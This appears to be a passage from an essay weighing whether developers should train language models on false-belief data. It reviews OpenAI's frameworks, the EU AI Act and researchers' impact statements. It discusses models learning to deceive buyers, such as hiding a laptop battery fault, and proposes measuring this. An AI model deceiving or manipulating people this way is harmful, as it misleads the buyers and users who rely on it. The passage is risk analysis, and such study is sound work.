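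In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*; Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

Manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that follow the code, which supports the EU's AI Act, must explain how they assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks but not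 for manipulation, where it relies mainly on monitoring after release.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulative techniques applies to how someone uses an AI system, and the company frameworks concern severe harm, so neither determines whether a developer should fine-tune a model on stories about beliefs. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, far more harm than a thousand dishonest laptop sales would cause.

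### What researchers disclose about the risks

Papers on this training often include a short impact statement with few measurements. Zhong and colleagues state that their work poses "minimal risk of harm" because they tested their models only on benchmarks. They also warn about manipulation and ask that people use their research only for science and education.

Han and colleagues see a "significant risk" of misuse if developers deploy such models without strong safeguards. They promise expert checks, a controlled release and guidelines for users, and argue that people should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. But the paper links to the code, so someone else could train a similar model without these protections. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so training one like it wouldn't require the resources of a large company.

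Future statements would be more useful if they reported how the training changed a model's success at deception compared with a control. For small models, an automated version of the laptop test would add little to the cost of the research.

### Three possible decisions

Supporters of going ahead with the training can argue that models have to understand what people mean, and that companies already treat this as a basic requirement. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its rules for model behaviour, and admitted that its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules. Supporters can also argue that leading models are already very persuasive, so the training would add little danger.

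However, if models already understand people so well that the training adds little danger, the training may also add little benefit. Simple prompts did better than false-belief training in the experiment by Gong, Chen and colleagues. A developer should at least show that training works better than a good prompt before accepting any added risk.

A developer could train the model only on cooperative tasks, where the person benefits from being understood, such as tutoring or fixing software. This is in line with Ward's idea of differential progress. The model would then get no practice in exploiting people and no reward for it.

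Theory-of-mind skills learned from cooperative tasks can also help a dishonest seller. The developer could measure this by training one copy of the model only on cooperative tasks and another on a mixture that includes competitive ones, then asking each to hide a battery fault from a buyer. If both hid it equally well, restricting training to cooperative tasks would help only against unprompted deception. That would still be valuable in a customer-service product, where the company controls the instructions.

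One reason to hold back is that developers can get the benefits of this training later, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They also have an alternative, a separate user-modelling agent, which produced larger gains in coding than false-belief training did.

But general training may give models the same ability anyway, and some defences, such as rewarding models for not misleading people, depend on it. The case against releasing a trained model is therefore much stronger than the case against studying one. An experiment on small models that stay inside the laboratory puts few people at risk other than the participants, and the researchers can tell them afterwards which claims were false.
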